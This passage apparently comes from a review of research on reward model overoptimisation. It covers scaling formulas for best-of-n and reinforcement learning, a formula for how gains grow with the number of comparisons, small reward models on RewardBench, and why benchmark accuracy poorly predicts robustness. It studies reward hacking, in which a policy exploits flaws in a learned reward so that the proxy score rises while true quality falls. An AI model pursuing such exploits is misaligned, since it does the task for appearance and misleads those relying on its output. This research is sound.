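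With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass the threshold. Training on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. Gao and colleagues warned that the finding about the threshold conflicted with other, internal results and might be peculiar to their setup. Experiments on control tasks with a few hundred labels show that the 2,000 figure is not general.

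They then optimised answers against each reward model in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. To measure how far either method moves from the original policy, they used the KL divergence, which averages, over the new policy's answers, the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in gold reward followed

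$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient α sets how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how soon it turns down. Both coefficients differ between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Overoptimisation occurs past the peak, where the learned reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls.

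Suppose, with invented numbers, that α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n. The gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt, and falls to zero at d = 5. If a better reward model halves β, the peak gain doubles, but reaching it would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. With a good enough reward model, the peak therefore requires more answers than anyone could sample in practice, so best-of-n never reaches the point of overoptimisation.

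Both coefficients changed smoothly with reward model size, roughly in line with its logarithm, though in reinforcement learning α hardly depended on size, so a larger reward model mainly delayed the decline. The effect of the number of comparisons was less regular, and Gao and colleagues gave no formula for it. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its prediction at n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

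Gao and colleagues' result is the opposite of what Tien and colleagues found in control, where larger reward networks often led to worse policies. The two results are compatible because Tien and colleagues' larger networks had more weights to fit to the comparisons, while a larger GPT-3 model has also learned better features from text before it is trained on comparisons. Gao and colleagues' experiment can't separate the benefit of those features from the effect of having more capacity to fit the labels.

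### A formula for the number of comparisons

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward network. Performance rose and then fell with these methods too, so removing the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimisation.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied the missing formula for the amount of data. Their judge is a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and they trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, going over the data once. For each trained model, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. With M comparisons, this peak followed

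$$a + b\sqrt{\log M}$$

For the smallest model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. It implies steeply diminishing returns, with half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons coming by about 10,000. The close fit also suggests little or no flat stretch below 2,000 comparisons like the one in 2022, perhaps because current pretrained models start with better features.

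The exact shape of the curve is less certain than the slowdown. For the smallest model, a curve in log M explained 99.0% of the variation, which is not meaningfully different from the square-root fit. The log curve fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. The square-root curve has a statistically significant advantage only for the two larger models.

A simple theory led Aouad and colleagues to this form. Suppose every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ, and a given prompt makes each answer relevant with probability p. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. At best, the policy picks the best of these, so the question is how good the best of m random draws can be. If Z is its advantage over the average answer, then for any t > 0

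$$e^{t\,\mathbb E[Z]} \le \mathbb E\left[e^{tZ}\right] \le m\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbb E[Z] \le \frac{\log m}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right side is smallest at t = √(2 log m)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 log m). Putting in m = 1 + 2pM, where the extra 1 covers the choice of an answer that nobody compared, gives the limit from data. A similar argument gives a limit of σ√(2K) for a policy whose KL divergence from the original is at most K. Together, the gain is at most

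$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

With σ = 1 and p = 0.01, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the data limit from 3.3 to 3.9. The formula also suggests optimising until K is about log(pM), because stopping earlier wastes information in the comparisons and continuing further risks overoptimisation.

The theory does not include reward model size or pretraining. It assumes that the rewards of different answers are unrelated, so comparing two answers gives no information about any others. In the experiments, however, every test prompt was new, so the models could succeed only by generalising from other prompts. The curve has the predicted shape, but a different mechanism must produce it. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough stand-in for generalisation, and nobody can measure it directly.

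Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so 600 comparisons came from two prompts and 300,000 from a thousand. Some of the improvement from adding data may therefore come from the greater variety of prompts, and a designer who collects one comparison per prompt might see a different curve.

The same form fitted all three model sizes with error-free labels, and the two smaller sizes with noisy labels, which disagreed with the error-free ones in 33.6% of pairs. But the study fits each size separately, so it doesn't show how many more comparisons would make up for having fewer parameters. It also doesn't train a policy. Best-of-n and the second method, which reweights the same 8,192 answers by their learned reward, only use answers that the original model already produces. A policy trained by reinforcement learning can move to answers that the original model would almost never give and that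 the reward model wasn't trained on.

### TinyRM

A large reward model takes a lot of compute to score thousands of candidate answers. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) trained models with 150 and 400 million parameters and tested them on RewardBench, a public collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model got right.

| Model | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety |
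|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyRM, one model per subject | 400 million each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 |
| TinyRM, one model for all subjects | 400 million | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 |
| TinyRM, one model per subject | 150 million each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 |
| OpenAssistant reward model | 400 million | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3 SteerLM reward model | 70 billion | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 |

In reasoning, a model with 400 million parameters slightly outperforms one 175 times as large, but it is well behind in chat. Among the small models, training data seems to matter more than size, since three specialists with 150 million parameters each have a higher average than one general model with 400 million. An extra round of training on conversations raised the chat score from 78.8 to 83.9 without adding parameters.

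The best reasoning model also had few weights trained on the comparisons. Pan used DoRA, which keeps the pretrained weight matrices fixed and learns a rescaling and a low-rank change to their direction. For a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns, a rank-8 change has about 16,000 parameters instead of a million. On reasoning, this worked much better than training the full matrices. However, Pan also froze some of the lower layers, chose the settings by a search, and did not test each technique separately, so DoRA's own contribution is unclear.

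The comparison with the 70-billion-parameter model is uneven, as Pan acknowledges. TinyRM reads the prompt and both answers together and fills in a blank that states which is better, whereas RewardBench normally has a reward model score each answer separately. Judging answers side by side is probably easier, and it produces a choice instead of a score. Ranking 16 candidates by comparing every pair takes 120 runs of the model, while a scalar head needs 16. The choices may also form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, which scores can't do. Pan did not train a policy with these models.

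### Benchmark accuracy and policy quality

Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs measures how a reward model handles typical answers, but optimisation selects the answers with the highest scores. Suppose a model ranks nearly all answers correctly, but one answer in a thousand is bad and gets an absurdly high score. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so the fault lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Best-of-n sampling, however, will select such an answer whenever it draws one. The chance of that is 1% with n = 10 and 63% with n = 1,000, so a reward model that is safe under light optimisation can be useless under heavy optimisation despite its high accuracy.

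Gao and colleagues tested whether two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and amount of data. They found only weak evidence for this at n = 1,000, even though the held-out answers came from the policy they were optimising, which should make the loss a better guide to robustness. A public benchmark contains answers from other models, so a high benchmark score is likely to be an even weaker guide.
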